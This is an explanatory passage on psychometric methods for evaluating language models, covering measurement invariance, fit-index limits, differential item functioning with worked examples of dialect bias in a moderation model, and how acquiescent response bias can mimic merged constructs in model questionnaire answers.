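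Scalar invariance adds a common zero point, which lets the software estimate the difference between the groups' averages. It failed in an anxiety questionnaire for parents of autistic children. Cole and Lacey report that, among children with the same level of social anxiety, parents were less likely to endorse items such as "is shy" if their child scored high on a separate social communication questionnaire. Comparing average answers to those items would have confused social anxiety with social communication.

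Answers on an ordered scale, such as one from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", have thresholds instead of a single intercept. The probability of choosing option k or a lower one is

P(x ≤ k) = σ(τₖ − λθ)

where τₖ (tau) is the threshold for option k. A five-option item has four thresholds, and scalar invariance requires all four to be equal across groups. A language model that avoids the extreme options will have different outer thresholds from people, even if its middle ones match. If it never uses an option at all, the analyst can't estimate the corresponding threshold and may have to combine that option with its neighbour.

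Full invariance also requires equal residual variances. Cole and Lacey distinguish it from first-order invariance, which requires only that the expected answer be the same at a given trait level. First-order invariance is enough for comparing averages but not raw correlations, because the group with less error in its answers will have higher correlations even if φ is the same.

### How much worse may the fit become?

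Suppose 500 people and 500 personas simulated by a language model answer three items about anxiety and three about sadness. The analyst gets these results:

| Level | χ² | Degrees of freedom | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 28 | 16 | 0.9957 | 0.027 |
| Metric | 33 | 20 | 0.9954 | 0.025 |
| Scalar | 61 | 24 | 0.9868 | 0.039 |

A factor model's degrees of freedom are the number of independent ways the data could contradict it. The metric step makes six pairs of loadings equal but frees two trait variances, so it adds four degrees of freedom. A chi-square difference test compares the rise in χ² with the rise expected by chance. For four degrees of freedom, the limit at the 5% level is 9.49. The metric step raises χ² by 5 and passes, but the scalar step raises it by 28 and fails.

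χ² grows with sample size. With 100 respondents instead of 1,000, the same differences in intercepts would raise it by only about 6 on average, so the scalar step would usually pass. Analysts therefore also use fit indices that depend less on sample size.

The comparative fit index, or CFI, measures how much of the misfit of a baseline model, in which all items are uncorrelated, the factor model removes:

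CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²_baseline − df_baseline)

The example uses a baseline χ² of 2,830 with 30 degrees of freedom. The root mean square error of approximation, or RMSEA, expresses the misfit per degree of freedom and respondent:

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × N))

where N is the number of respondents. RMSEA improves slightly at the metric step in the example, because the extra constraints add more degrees of freedom than misfit.

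Analysts usually accept a level of invariance if CFI falls by no more than 0.01. This limit comes from Cheung and Rensvold, who in 2002 simulated pairs of groups and examined how 20 fit indices changed as they added invariance constraints. They recommended the change in CFI and two other measures because they did not depend on sample size or the factor model's complexity. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance* (2008), Meade, Johnson and Braddy used simulated data that they knew were not invariant. They also preferred the change in CFI to chi-square tests, but suggested a stricter limit of 0.002. Both simulations predate large language models.

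In the example, CFI falls by 0.0086 at the scalar step, so the personas would pass under the customary limit and fail under the stricter one, as they did on the chi-square test. RMSEA rises by 0.014, just within a common limit of 0.015, but some programs multiply it by the square root of the number of groups, which would make the rise 0.019 and put it above the limit. A study that reports only that "scalar invariance held" omits the rule used to reach that conclusion.

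Some researchers have borrowed the 0.002 limit to test whether φ is 1. Rönkkö and Cho show that this only replaces the χ² limit of 3.84 with 1 plus 0.002 times the baseline misfit, which would be 6.6 in the example. The test still wouldn't show whether φ is far enough from 1 to treat the concepts as distinct.

### When the groups are people and models

If people's answers need two factors and an AI model's answers need only one, configural invariance fails, because the number of traits differs. This is the closest that invariance testing comes to detecting merged concepts directly. But an analyst who fits the two-factor model to both groups can miss the failure, because a one-factor model is the same as a two-factor model with φ equal to 1, so the two-factor model will fit the merged answers just as well. The χ², CFI and RMSEA may all indicate excellent fit, and the only sign of the failure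 may be the estimate of φ in the AI model's group, or a software warning about it. The analyst therefore has to test φ in each group separately.

The later levels don't close this gap, because none of them constrains φ, which is a property of the traits rather than the items. Cole and Lacey classify group differences in how traits vary together as impact. Answers could pass all four levels with a φ of 0.60 among people and 0.97 among personas. To test that difference, the analyst can constrain φ to be equal in both groups after the metric level and check whether the fit gets worse. Without metric invariance, the comparison is doubtful, because the two values of φ may describe traits with different content.

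A single factor in a panel of models may also reflect model size, which has no counterpart in people. Larger models tend to do better on most tasks, so two abilities can rise together across a panel even if each model keeps them apart. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted factor models to results from a public leaderboard and found a dominant factor that appeared to reflect model size. When Kearns included size in the statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved.

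Sühr and colleagues found that a personality item had different loadings for people and for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The item asks whether the respondent is inventive and is meant to measure open-mindedness. Among 470 people, its loading on that trait was 0.60, so the trait explained 36% of the variance in the answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or 6% of the variance, and the item did not load above 0.3 on any of the five traits. They conclude that the item can't measure the personality of language models, whether because it works differently for them or because their answers don't follow the same traits at all.

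The comparison is less formal than a multi-group factor model. Sühr and colleagues used principal component analysis, a simpler relative of factor analysis, and had to leave out 18 of the questionnaire's 60 items because GPT-4 always gave the same answer to them. The loadings are also standardized, so they shrink when a trait varies less, even if the item works the same way. Suppose the raw loading and the standard deviation of the error are both 0.5 for people and for a model. If the trait's standard deviation is 1 among people and 0.2 across the model's runs, the standardized loadings will be 0.71 and 0.20. Repeated runs of one model may well differ very little in any trait. But Sühr and colleagues report that they also found no invariance when they created more variation with personas or a random first answer, so low variation probably doesn't fully explain the result.

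A failure at the metric level means some items are better signs of the trait in one group than in the other. For example, people who report a racing heart may be more anxious than those who don't, while a model that has learned to deny having a body may deny a racing heart in every run. If the loadings match but the intercepts don't, answers change with the trait by the same amount in both groups, but the model gives higher or lower answers than people at the same trait level. A claim that the model is "more agreeable than the average person" would then have no clear meaning. Unequal residual variances mean one group's answers are noisier, which can happen because the researcher changed the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. None of these later failures shows by itself that the model merges two concepts.

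The standard multi-group model also assumes that the two groups are independent, but when people and a model rate the same comments, each comment appears in both groups. The researcher can randomly assign half of the comments to each group, or use a factor model that allows the two ratings of a comment to correlate.

### Partial invariance

Often only a few items cause a failure. The analyst can then free their loadings or intercepts and keep the others equal, which produces partial invariance. In the persona example, freeing one intercept might reduce χ² from 61 to 36 while using one degree of freedom. The scalar step would then pass, and the other five items would determine the difference in average trait levels.

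This difference is only as trustworthy as the assumption that the items the analyst held equal are invariant. Suppose all three anxiety items have a loading of 10 on a 100-point scale, and the personas score 5, 5 and 17 points higher than people. If the first two items are invariant, the personas are 0.5 units more anxious, and they score 12 points higher on the third item than that difference predicts. If only the third is invariant, they are 1.7 units more anxious, and they score 12 points lower on each of the other two than predicted. Both versions reproduce the averages exactly, and the first isn't necessarily true just because it frees fewer intercepts. The analyst needs some other reason to trust an item as an anchor.

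Raw totals are still misleading in either case, because they include the items that failed. The search for parameters to free can also fit chance patterns in the sample, which is a reason to repeat the analysis on new answers. Cole and Lacey say there is no single right answer to how many failures are too many, and that it isn't clear whether to count items, count parameters or measure the size of the differences.

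Letting items load on more than one trait can hide merged concepts. Suppose a moderation model's insult items also respond to threats. If the analyst lets each insult item load on the threat trait as well, the fit improves and φ, the estimated correlation between the two traits, may fall until they look distinct. The extra loadings are then the evidence of conflation, and the analyst should report them as a finding rather than treat them as a repair to the model.

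## How does DIF analysis find items that treat matched groups differently?

DIF analysis tests one item at a time, whereas the invariance levels in a factor model constrain all the items at once. The analyst matches respondents from two groups on the trait and checks whether their answers to the item still differ. The group of concern is called the focal group, and the group it is compared with is called the reference group.

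Exam analyses usually match students by total score. The overall gap between groups on an item is a poor guide to its DIF, which is the gap that remains among matched students. In an example from Briggs's *Differential Item Functioning*, 755 female and 745 male students took a 31-item mathematics test. On one item, 54.6% of the males and 47.0% of the females answered correctly, but the gap among students with similar totals was classified as negligible. On another, the females were only three percentage points ahead, but the gap among students with similar totals was larger and was classified as moderate.

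Matching on the total score risks circularity because the analyst uses possibly biased scores to search for biased questions, a concern Zieky (2003) acknowledges in *A DIF Primer*. When the respondents are texts rated by an AI model, the analyst can match them on a separate measure instead, such as human ratings of the same texts.

### The Mantel–Haenszel procedure

Suppose human raters sort comments in two dialects into three bands of hostility, with 100 comments per dialect in each band. A moderation model then flags some of them:

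| Human-rated hostility | Flagged in dialect A | Flagged in dialect B | Odds in A | Odds in B | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Medium | 40 | 60 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| High | 80 | 90 | 4.00 | 9.00 | 2.25 |

The odds of a flag are the number of flagged comments divided by the number of unflagged ones. In every band, the odds are 2.25 times as high for dialect B. Mantel and Haenszel devised a way to combine such ratios in 1959 for studies of disease, and Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, described how to use it on test items. The combined odds ratio is

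OR = Σ(B flagged × A unflagged / n) / Σ(A flagged × B unflagged / n)

where n is the number of comments in a band, here 200, and Σ means adding up the bands. The top comes to 9 + 18 + 9 = 36 and the bottom to 4 + 8 + 4 = 16, so the common ratio is 36/16, or 2.25.

The result doesn't depend on how many comments of each dialect fall in each band. Suppose the 300 comments in dialect B were 200 mild, 50 medium and 50 hostile, with the same flag rate in each band as before. The model would then flag 115 of them (38%), compared with 130 of the 300 in dialect A (43%). The odds ratio would still be 2.25, even though the totals would make the model look more lenient towards dialect B.

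The bands need to be narrow. If dialect B's comments sit near the top of each band and dialect A's near the bottom, part of the ratio reflects impact rather than DIF. Three bands would be coarse for real data. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) used ten bands.

### How much DIF is a lot?

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American organization that develops exams, converts the odds ratio to a scale of item difficulty by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35. The ratio is the reference group's odds divided by the focal group's, so a negative result means that the item was harder for the focal group. In the dialect example, if dialect B is the focal group, the result is positive, at about 1.9 (2.35 × ln 2.25). Here a positive result means that the focal group has higher odds of being flagged, rather than of answering correctly.

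ETS sorts items into three categories, which Zieky describes. Category A holds items whose DIF is below 1 in absolute value or not significantly different from zero. Category C holds items whose DIF is at least 1.5 in absolute value and significantly greater than 1. Category B holds the rest. DIF values of 1 and 1.5 correspond to odds ratios of about 1.53 and 1.89.

The dialect example barely meets the rule for category C. Its standard error is 0.48, so the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is about 1.1. With half as many comments and the same flag rates, the lower end would drop to about 0.8 and the item would move to category B, although its estimated DIF would still be 1.9. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the rule for category C often has low detection rates even with large samples, so an item outside category C may still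 have serious DIF.

A DIF value of 1.9 would be unusual on a professionally written exam. Maeda and Lu examined 42,176 mathematics and English questions for American schools, and only about 1.2% had DIF of 1.5 or more between male and female students. The writers of those questions had followed fairness guidelines, so the figure isn't a fair standard for a moderation model that nobody has screened.

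The same odds ratio can correspond to different gaps in percentage points. In the dialect example, the gap in flag rates is 10 percentage points in the low and high bands but 20 in the middle. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) explains that ETS uses the Mantel–Haenszel procedure to detect DIF and standardization to describe it. Standardization averages the percentage-point gaps, weighted by the number of focal-group respondents in each band. Here the average is 13.3 points, which a developer may find easier to interpret than an odds ratio.

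Many models give graded scores instead of flags. For these scores, Maeda and Lu average the gaps in the same way and divide by the pooled standard deviation to get an effect size. They count an effect size of at least 0.17 as intermediate DIF and at least 0.25 as large, if it is statistically significant. For example, if matched comments in dialect B score 4 points higher on average and the standard deviation is 20, the effect size is 0.20, which is intermediate if significant.

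### When the gap depends on the trait level

The item response model can describe DIF in a single equation. For the focal group, the probability P of a positive answer is given by

logit P = (a + γ)θ + d + δ

where logit P is the natural logarithm of the odds, a is the item's discrimination and d is an intercept, equal to −ab in terms of the difficulty b. In the reference group, γ (gamma) and δ (delta) are zero. If only δ differs from zero, the item has uniform DIF, and the log odds differ by the same amount at every trait level. If γ differs from zero, the item has non-uniform DIF, and the gap depends on θ.

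If the three bands are coded as θ = −1, 0 and 1, the dialect example fits this equation exactly, with a = 1.79, d = −0.41, δ = 0.81 and γ = 0.

Now suppose the model flags 10, 50 and 90 comments in dialect A and 20, 50 and 80 in dialect B. The odds ratios are 2.25, 1 and 0.44, and the Mantel–Haenszel ratio is 1 because the differences in the outer bands cancel. In the equation, δ is zero but γ is −0.81, compared with an a of 2.20. The model's flags follow hostility less closely in dialect B, where it flags too many harmless comments and misses too many hostile ones. An analyst who relied on the combined ratio would miss this serious fault.

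Logistic regression can detect both kinds of DIF. The analyst fits three models to the answers on one item. The simplest predicts them from the matching score S alone, the next adds the group G, and the fullest also adds the product of the two:

logit P = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG

If adding G improves the fit significantly, the item has uniform DIF. If adding the product improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform. Briggs tested the mathematics item with the largest Mantel–Haenszel statistic this way. Adding the students' sex improved the fit by a chi-square of 18.5 on one degree of freedom, far above the 5% limit of 3.84. Adding the product improved it by only 0.002, so there was no sign that the male advantage changed with ability.

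Simulations have compared these procedures. *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (1993) notes that the Mantel–Haenszel procedure was not designed to detect non-uniform DIF. Penfield (2003), in *Applying the Breslow-Day Test of Trend in Odds Ratio Heterogeneity*, added a test of whether the odds ratio rises or falls across the bands, and the combination had good power in a variety of conditions. For uniform DIF, Kondratek and Grudniewska (2014), in *Comparison of Mantel–Haenszel with IRT procedures for DIF detection*, found that Mantel–Haenszel was more powerful than a likelihood-ratio test in an item response model.

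### SIBTEST and likelihood-ratio tests

SIBTEST, which Shealy and Stout published in 1993, estimates a weighted difference in average scores between matched groups, much as standardization does. It also applies a regression correction for the false DIF that arises when the matching score is noisy and the groups have different averages. SIBTEST can examine a bundle of items together, which helps when several have small DIF in the same direction. For example, a moderation model might be slightly too strict about dialect B on each of ten criteria, with no single difference large enough to detect alone.

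A likelihood-ratio test can detect DIF without matching on an observed score. The analyst fits an item response model to both groups at once, using anchor items to set the common scale. The first fit holds the studied item's a and d equal across groups, and the second lets both differ. If the item has no DIF, twice the gain in log-likelihood follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, so a value above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level.

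When items differ in discrimination, an item response model matches respondents better than a total score does. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, point out that the total score contains all the information the answers give about θ under the Rasch model, but not under the two-parameter model. Under the two-parameter model, two respondents with the same total can have different expected trait levels depending on which items they got right, and a fair item may seem to have DIF if the groups have different trait distributions. However, the likelihood-ratio test relies on an item response model that may fit badly. Wallin and Huang cite research in which fitting symmetric S-shaped curves to items with asymmetric curves produced artificial DIF.

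### What can cause DIF?

A fair item can have DIF if the matching leaves out part of what the test is supposed to measure. Zieky gives the example of a mathematics test with many algebra questions and only a few geometry questions. Total scores match people mainly on algebra, so the geometry questions may have high DIF simply because the groups differ in geometry. Maeda and Lu found signs of this on a large scale when they trained language models to predict DIF from the text of a question. Many of the words that contributed most to the predictions belonged to minor topics the exam was meant to cover.

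Chen, Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data*, treat DIF more generally as the effect of a second trait. Answers depend on this trait as well as on θ, and its distribution differs between groups even among respondents with the same θ. A moderation model could therefore produce the dialect example without responding to dialect itself. If its hostility score also rises with profanity, and equally hostile comments contain more swearing in dialect B, the model will flag comments in dialect B more often. The analyst would find a difference between groups, but the underlying error would be that the model conflates hostility with profanity.

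One check is to match comments on profanity as well as hostility. If the odds ratio falls to about 1, profanity becomes a plausible explanation for the DIF, but Wallin and Huang caution that a smaller gap after matching on another variable doesn't prove that variable caused the DIF. A more direct test would be to remove the swearing from a comment while keeping its hostility the same.

### The anchor problem

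All the procedures that match on the test's own items depend on which items the analyst trusts, just as partial invariance does. Suppose the model applies five criteria to each comment, and all five have a discrimination of 1 and no non-uniform DIF. For comments in dialect B, the equation is then

logit P = θ + d + δ

Adding a constant c to the θ of every comment in dialect B and subtracting c from every δ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the answers whether the comments in dialect B are more hostile or the model is stricter with them.

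Wallin and Huang show how much can depend on this with five items whose DIF is

(0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8)

The first three items are invariant. An analyst who doesn't know that might choose the fifth as the anchor, which sets its DIF to zero. This makes c equal to 0.8, and the DIF becomes

(−0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2, 0)

The focal group's average on the trait also rises by 0.8. If the items are the five moderation criteria, the first solution implies that the model is too strict with dialect B on two of them. The second implies that comments in dialect B are more hostile on average, and that the model is too lenient with them on four. Both solutions predict the same answers, so more data from these items could not show which is correct.

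The differences in DIF between items stay the same when the anchor changes. In both solutions, the fifth item's DIF is 0.2 higher than the fourth's and 0.8 higher than that of each of the first three. An analyst can therefore show that two items treat the groups differently relative to each other, but not which of them has DIF.

Using several anchors helps only if the invariant ones outnumber or conflict with the others. If the analyst assumes that the first and fifth items are both invariant, no single value of c satisfies both assumptions, and the poor fit may reveal the mistake. But two items that each had DIF of 0.8 would agree perfectly as anchors, because agreement is evidence that anchors have the same DIF, which need not be zero.

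### Bias shared by all items

In the extreme case, every item has the same DIF, and all of the bias looks like impact. For example, if all five criteria have a δ of 0.8, setting c to 0.8 turns the DIF into (0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The same happens with unequal discriminations whenever each item's δ is c times its a. Briggs calls this the fundamental problem of DIF analysis: matching on the test's own items cannot distinguish bias from impact if all the items are biased against the same group.

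This matters more for AI models than for most exams. An exam's questions may come from many writers, who are unlikely to all make the same mistake, but a moderation model's scores all come from one system. If that system associates a dialect with hostility, it could easily raise every score it gives to comments in that dialect. A DIF analysis that matched comments on the model's own total would then detect no problem. Similarly, if translation made every question in a benchmark harder by the same amount, the effect would look like lower ability in that language.

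Detecting a shared bias requires matching on a measure from outside the test, which is why the dialect example uses human ratings, but those ratings must also be fair. In the example, each band of hostility raises the log odds by 1.79, so a δ of 0.81 equals a little under half a band. If the raters had underrated hostility in dialect B by that much, the model's extra flags would be correct, whereas an equal error in the other direction would make the model's true bias about twice as large as it seemed. An analyst can report how large a rating error would overturn the finding, then look for evidence on whether the raters could have made it.

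If a researcher can rewrite a comment in another dialect without making it more or less hostile, the two versions can be compared without relying on the raters' severity ratings. Each pair then forms its own band, and the Mantel–Haenszel ratio is the number of pairs in which the model flags only the dialect B version, divided by the number in which it flags only the other version. Pairs in which the model flags both versions or neither don't affect the ratio. If the model flags only the dialect B version in 60 pairs and only the other version in 20, the ratio is 3.

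### Choosing anchors from the data

Often the analyst has no outside match and no good reason to trust a particular item. Several methods then choose the common scale from the answers themselves. Since the answers fit equally well for any value of c, each method has to assume something about the pattern of DIF. The example from Wallin and Huang shows the effect:

| Assumption | c | Resulting DIF |
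|---|---|---|
| The first item is invariant | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8 |
| The fifth item is invariant | 0.8 | −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2, 0 |
| DIF averages zero | 0.28 | −0.28, −0.28, −0.28, 0.32, 0.52 |
| The sizes of the DIF add up to as little as possible | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8 |

Purification is the oldest of these methods. ETS runs a preliminary analysis, removes items with high DIF from the matching score and repeats the analysis. Other versions continue until two consecutive rounds flag the same items. Matching on a total score roughly sets the average DIF to zero, so the example would start from the third row of the table. If the analyst removes items with an absolute DIF above 0.43, which equals 1 on the ETS scale, only the fifth item is removed at first. The average of the remaining four is 0.15, so the fourth item's DIF now appears to be 0.45, and it is removed too. The three items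 that remain are the invariant ones.

This works because most of the items were fair. Suppose the DIF had been (0, 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8). The average is 0.48, so the first round estimates −0.48 for the two fair items and 0.32 for the three biased ones. The analyst removes the fair items, and the procedure converges with the biased ones as anchors. Wallin and Huang note that convergence doesn't establish that the remaining items are invariant.

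Zwick found that purification improves detection when most of the DIF runs in one direction, but can reduce it when the DIF is balanced, because the total score already matches people well. Zwick still advises purification when the analyst knows nothing about the likely pattern. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* that purification uses the same answers to choose the anchors and to test the other items, so the final p-values don't properly control the rate of false alarms.

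Regularized methods estimate DIF for all items at once. The software maximizes the log-likelihood minus a penalty, λΣ|δ|, where λ sets the penalty's strength. With a large enough λ, many estimates of δ become exactly zero, and the corresponding items serve as anchors. These methods assume sparsity, meaning that few items have DIF. An item with an estimated δ of zero may still have DIF, because the penalty can shrink real effects to zero. It may also have non-uniform DIF if the analyst penalized only δ.

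Chen and colleagues use sparsity to fix the scale instead. Among solutions that fit equally well, they choose the one with the smallest total absolute DIF. When the discriminations are equal, this sets the median DIF to zero, which gives the correct answer for (0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). It fails for (0, 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8), because the total is 2.4 in the true solution but only 1.6 when the three biased items are treated as fair. The method can give valid confidence intervals and p-values without known anchors, but it needs a large enough share of items to be free of DIF.

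Approximate invariance, a Bayesian method, doesn't require any item to be exactly invariant. It assumes that the δs are small and scattered around zero. In the five-item example, it would favour a solution near the one in which DIF averages zero, unless the analyst also had prior information about impact. If a model is slightly too strict with one group on every item, the δs don't average zero, and the method will count that strictness as a group difference in the trait.

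Wallin and Huang recommend reporting the disagreement when plausible assumptions lead to different conclusions. Goodness of fit can't distinguish between solutions that differ only in c.

### When the groups are unknown

When the analyst doesn't know which groups to compare, a tree-based method can search the respondents' recorded characteristics for the splits at which item parameters change most. For example, it might show that a moderation model treats a dialect differently only in short comments about politics, even though neither dialect nor topic has much effect alone. The relevant characteristics must be among those recorded, and the significance tests must correct for the number of splits tried.

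Mixture models infer the groups from the answers. They estimate each respondent's probability of belonging to each latent class and allow item parameters to differ between classes. Wallin and Huang cite a study in which the latent classes behind DIF corresponded only weakly to the characteristic that a conventional analysis would have used to group respondents. For a moderation model, such a class might contain sarcastic comments or quotations, which the developer hadn't thought to label.

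Several classes can appear even when no item has DIF. If the items work the same way in every class, the classes differ only in their trait levels, and the model is equivalent to a single-class model with an unusually shaped distribution of θ. A sample with many harmless comments and a small cluster of very hostile ones could produce two such classes. The analyst should therefore check whether letting item parameters differ between classes improves on a model that already allows for such a distribution.

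Mixture models still need anchors or an assumption such as sparsity, because a bias that all items share within a class looks the same as a difference in that class's average trait level. They also assume that the rest of the model is correct, since an omitted trait can show up as an extra class. Even a well-fitting class has no label, so the analyst has to read its comments to work out what they have in common.

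## Do models keep apart the traits that human questionnaires separate?

Human questionnaires are a good place to look for merged concepts because psychologists have already studied which of their traits are distinct in people. Language models' answers often vary along fewer dimensions than people's do. But much of this pattern can arise without any merged concept if a model tends to choose high or low numbers, or if the prompt includes too little information about the person the model is supposed to simulate.

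*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) lists 2023 work by Dorner and colleagues among critiques of personality tests for language models. According to these critiques, models agreed with items regardless of content, and their answers did not group into the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), even though the usual reliability coefficients were high.

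### One component behind 45 questionnaires

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, empathy, emotion regulation and well-being. It reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and looked for the main dimensions behind the scores. The first principal component explained 47.1% of the variance between models, and the second explained 12.0%. Scores on 32 of the questionnaires had a correlation with the first component above 0.5 in absolute value. The correlation was 0.95 for a measure of empathy, 0.94 for mindfulness and 0.91 for need for closure, a desire for definite answers.

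The component partly reflects how readily a model endorses statements about having feelings and bodily sensations. When the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less on many items, including some about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. The component correlated at 0.86 with a score that gave more weight to items where disagreement fell more. Human raters also judged 289 of the items on six properties. Answers to items about inner life tended to rise with the component, and answers to socially desirable items tended to fall. Together, the six properties explained only 22% of the variation in how items related to the component, so its meaning is still mostly unexplained.

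Each questionnaire's score captures only the main direction in which the models differed on that questionnaire, so the 47.1% figure doesn't mean that the models gave nearly the same answers to half the questions. HEXACO, an inventory of six personality traits, is reduced to a single score, so the analysis can't show whether those six traits have merged.

Like any panel study, it also can't show whether a single model merges concepts. If some developers train their models to deny having feelings and others don't, scores for anxiety and joy will rise and fall together across the panel, even if every model can tell an anxious person from a joyful one. The study shows that models differ from each other largely along one dimension, which is distinct from merging concepts or merging groups in the sense used here.

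### How response bias imitates merged concepts

Differences in response bias can also make unrelated questionnaires correlate across a panel. Meyer and colleagues measured this bias with items worded in opposite directions. "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item for neuroticism, because agreement indicates more of the trait. "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Let B be the number of points by which a respondent's answers run high whatever the item says. On a scale from 1 to 5, the respondent's average raw answers are then

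forward items: θ + B

reverse items: 6 − θ + B

A higher trait level moves the two averages in opposite directions, while a higher bias moves both upwards. If random error is negligible, the correlation between the two averages across respondents is

r = (Var(B) − Var(θ)) / (Var(B) + Var(θ))

and the bias accounts for a share (1 + r)/2 of the variance.

Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire that has roughly equal numbers of forward and reverse items. For each trait, they correlated respondents' average answers to the forward items with their average answers to the reverse items. Across the five traits, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models. Response bias accounted for 9–16% of the variance between people and 81–90% of the variance between models. The correlations among models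 still ranged from +0.55 to +0.74 after excluding five models that gave the same answer to every item.

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward items for neuroticism and 3.6 on the reverse items. Its estimated trait level is 3.3, close to the midpoint, and its bias is 0.9. A researcher who used only the forward items would score it 4.2 and call it neurotic, while one who used only the reverse items would recode 3.6 as 2.4 and call it calm.

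The percentages are relative, and the models' estimated trait levels were all near the middle of the scale, so a moderate bias could account for most of the differences between models. The ten proprietary models had less bias than the open ones. They had about as much bias as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion. Among open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, bias declined only slightly with size, and the trend was not significant for any trait.

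To see how this bias could imitate merged concepts, suppose two traits are unrelated across a panel of models and have equal variance. The researcher measures both with forward-keyed items only, and the same bias affects both scales:

score₁ = θ₁ + B

score₂ = θ₂ + B

The traits contribute nothing to the covariance of the scores, so it equals Var(B). Dividing by the variance of either score gives

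r = Var(B) / (Var(θ) + Var(B))

which is the share of the variance that comes from bias. If that share is 85%, the two scores correlate at 0.85, although no model has merged the concepts. Correcting for measurement error doesn't help, because the bias is systematic and the correction treats it as part of the trait. The result would sit right at the usual HTMT threshold.

Reverse-keyed items reduce the problem, but a few are not enough. If a quarter of the items on each scale are reverse-keyed, half of the bias cancels, but the scores still correlate at 0.59. The correlation falls to zero when half the items are reverse-keyed. The bias can also hide a real merger. Suppose two scales measure the same trait, one with only forward items and the other with only reverse items. After recoding, their scores are θ + B and θ − B, where θ is the trait and B is the bias. If bias again makes up 85% of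 the variance, the scores correlate at −0.70, and the analyst might conclude that the model treats the two concepts as opposites.

The calculation assumes that a model has the same bias on both scales. Meyer and colleagues found that bias was most stable within a questionnaire and less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. If the biases on two scales correlate at 0.6, the correlation between the scores would fall from 0.85 to 0.51, which is still large for two unrelated traits.

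The bias also distorts estimates of reliability. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 scales and tasks, including 24 measures of risk-taking. Scales with a larger share of reverse-keyed items had lower average correlations between items, and this relationship was stronger among models (r = −0.95) than among people (r = −0.41). On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, Cronbach's alpha for the models was between 0.85 and 0.96, which would normally suggest a well-measured trait. On balanced scales, the average correlation between items was close to zero. Behavioural tasks had the same problem. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that tends to choose the label "B" will look like a risk-taker.

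The pattern held in all ten prompting conditions the researchers tried. It doesn't look like a simple effect of training models to be agreeable, because some models tended to give high answers and others low ones. Reversing the response scale for every item did not help, but reversing it for only half the items might. Nobody had tried this when Meyer and colleagues wrote.

These results show that a correlation between forward-keyed scales across a panel of models is poor evidence of merged concepts or merged groups. They don't show that either kind of merging occurs. If all the items are forward-keyed, an analyst can't use the answers to distinguish the bias from a trait that the scales share. Including reverse-keyed items as well lets the analyst add the bias to the factor model as an extra trait that affects all raw answers equally.

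Response bias may also contribute to the component behind the 45 questionnaires, but can't fully explain it. A general tendency to agree would raise answers to all items together, but in that study, answers to an item about friendship at work rose with the component while answers to one about loneliness fell.

### A survey in which models kept three constructs apart

*AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence in the other direction. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 each completed a 13-item survey about Amazon's product recommendations 500 times. The items measure how useful the recommendations are, how easy they are to use and whether the respondent intends to keep buying from Amazon. To create variation, the researchers began each run with a random answer to a random question, and the model then answered the remaining questions with all the earlier answers in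 view.

All four models met the Fornell–Larcker criterion, as did 248 human respondents. That criterion is a poor test, but the correlations between constructs also suggest that the models distinguished them. For GPT-4o, these correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.62, compared with 0.48 to 0.75 for people. Correcting GPT-4o's highest correlation for measurement error, using its two lowest reliabilities (0.91 and 0.92), raises it only to 0.68.

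A run that began with a random 7 may well have continued with high answers. Because all 13 items are forward-keyed, this would have pushed the correlations up. Such response bias would be a serious weakness if the correlations were high, but it can't explain why they were so moderate.

However, similar wording within each set of items might explain this result. All four items on ease of use begin with "It is easy to", and three of the four items on purchase intentions mention buying products from Amazon in nearly the same words. A model that simply gave similar answers to similar sentences would also meet the criterion. Items that varied the wording within each construct would be a harder test.

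The models also related the constructs differently than people did. Among people, intention to buy depended much more on ease of use than on usefulness (standardized coefficients of 0.65 and 0.22). In all four models, usefulness mattered more than ease of use. For GPT-4o, the coefficients were 0.30 for ease of use and 0.46 for usefulness. Li and colleagues count this as agreement with the human data because all the coefficients are positive and significant. But a market researcher deciding whether to make the recommendations simpler or more relevant would get the wrong answer from the models. The study is evidence that the models kept the concepts in this survey separate, but that did not make their simulated answers accurate.

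### Should models take human tests at all?

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests to attribute human traits to AI models. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. Test developers choose and score items using data from a particular human population. A model doesn't belong to that population, so the loadings may not transfer. Even if they did, the trait itself might not exist in models, since psychologists derived it from human behaviour.

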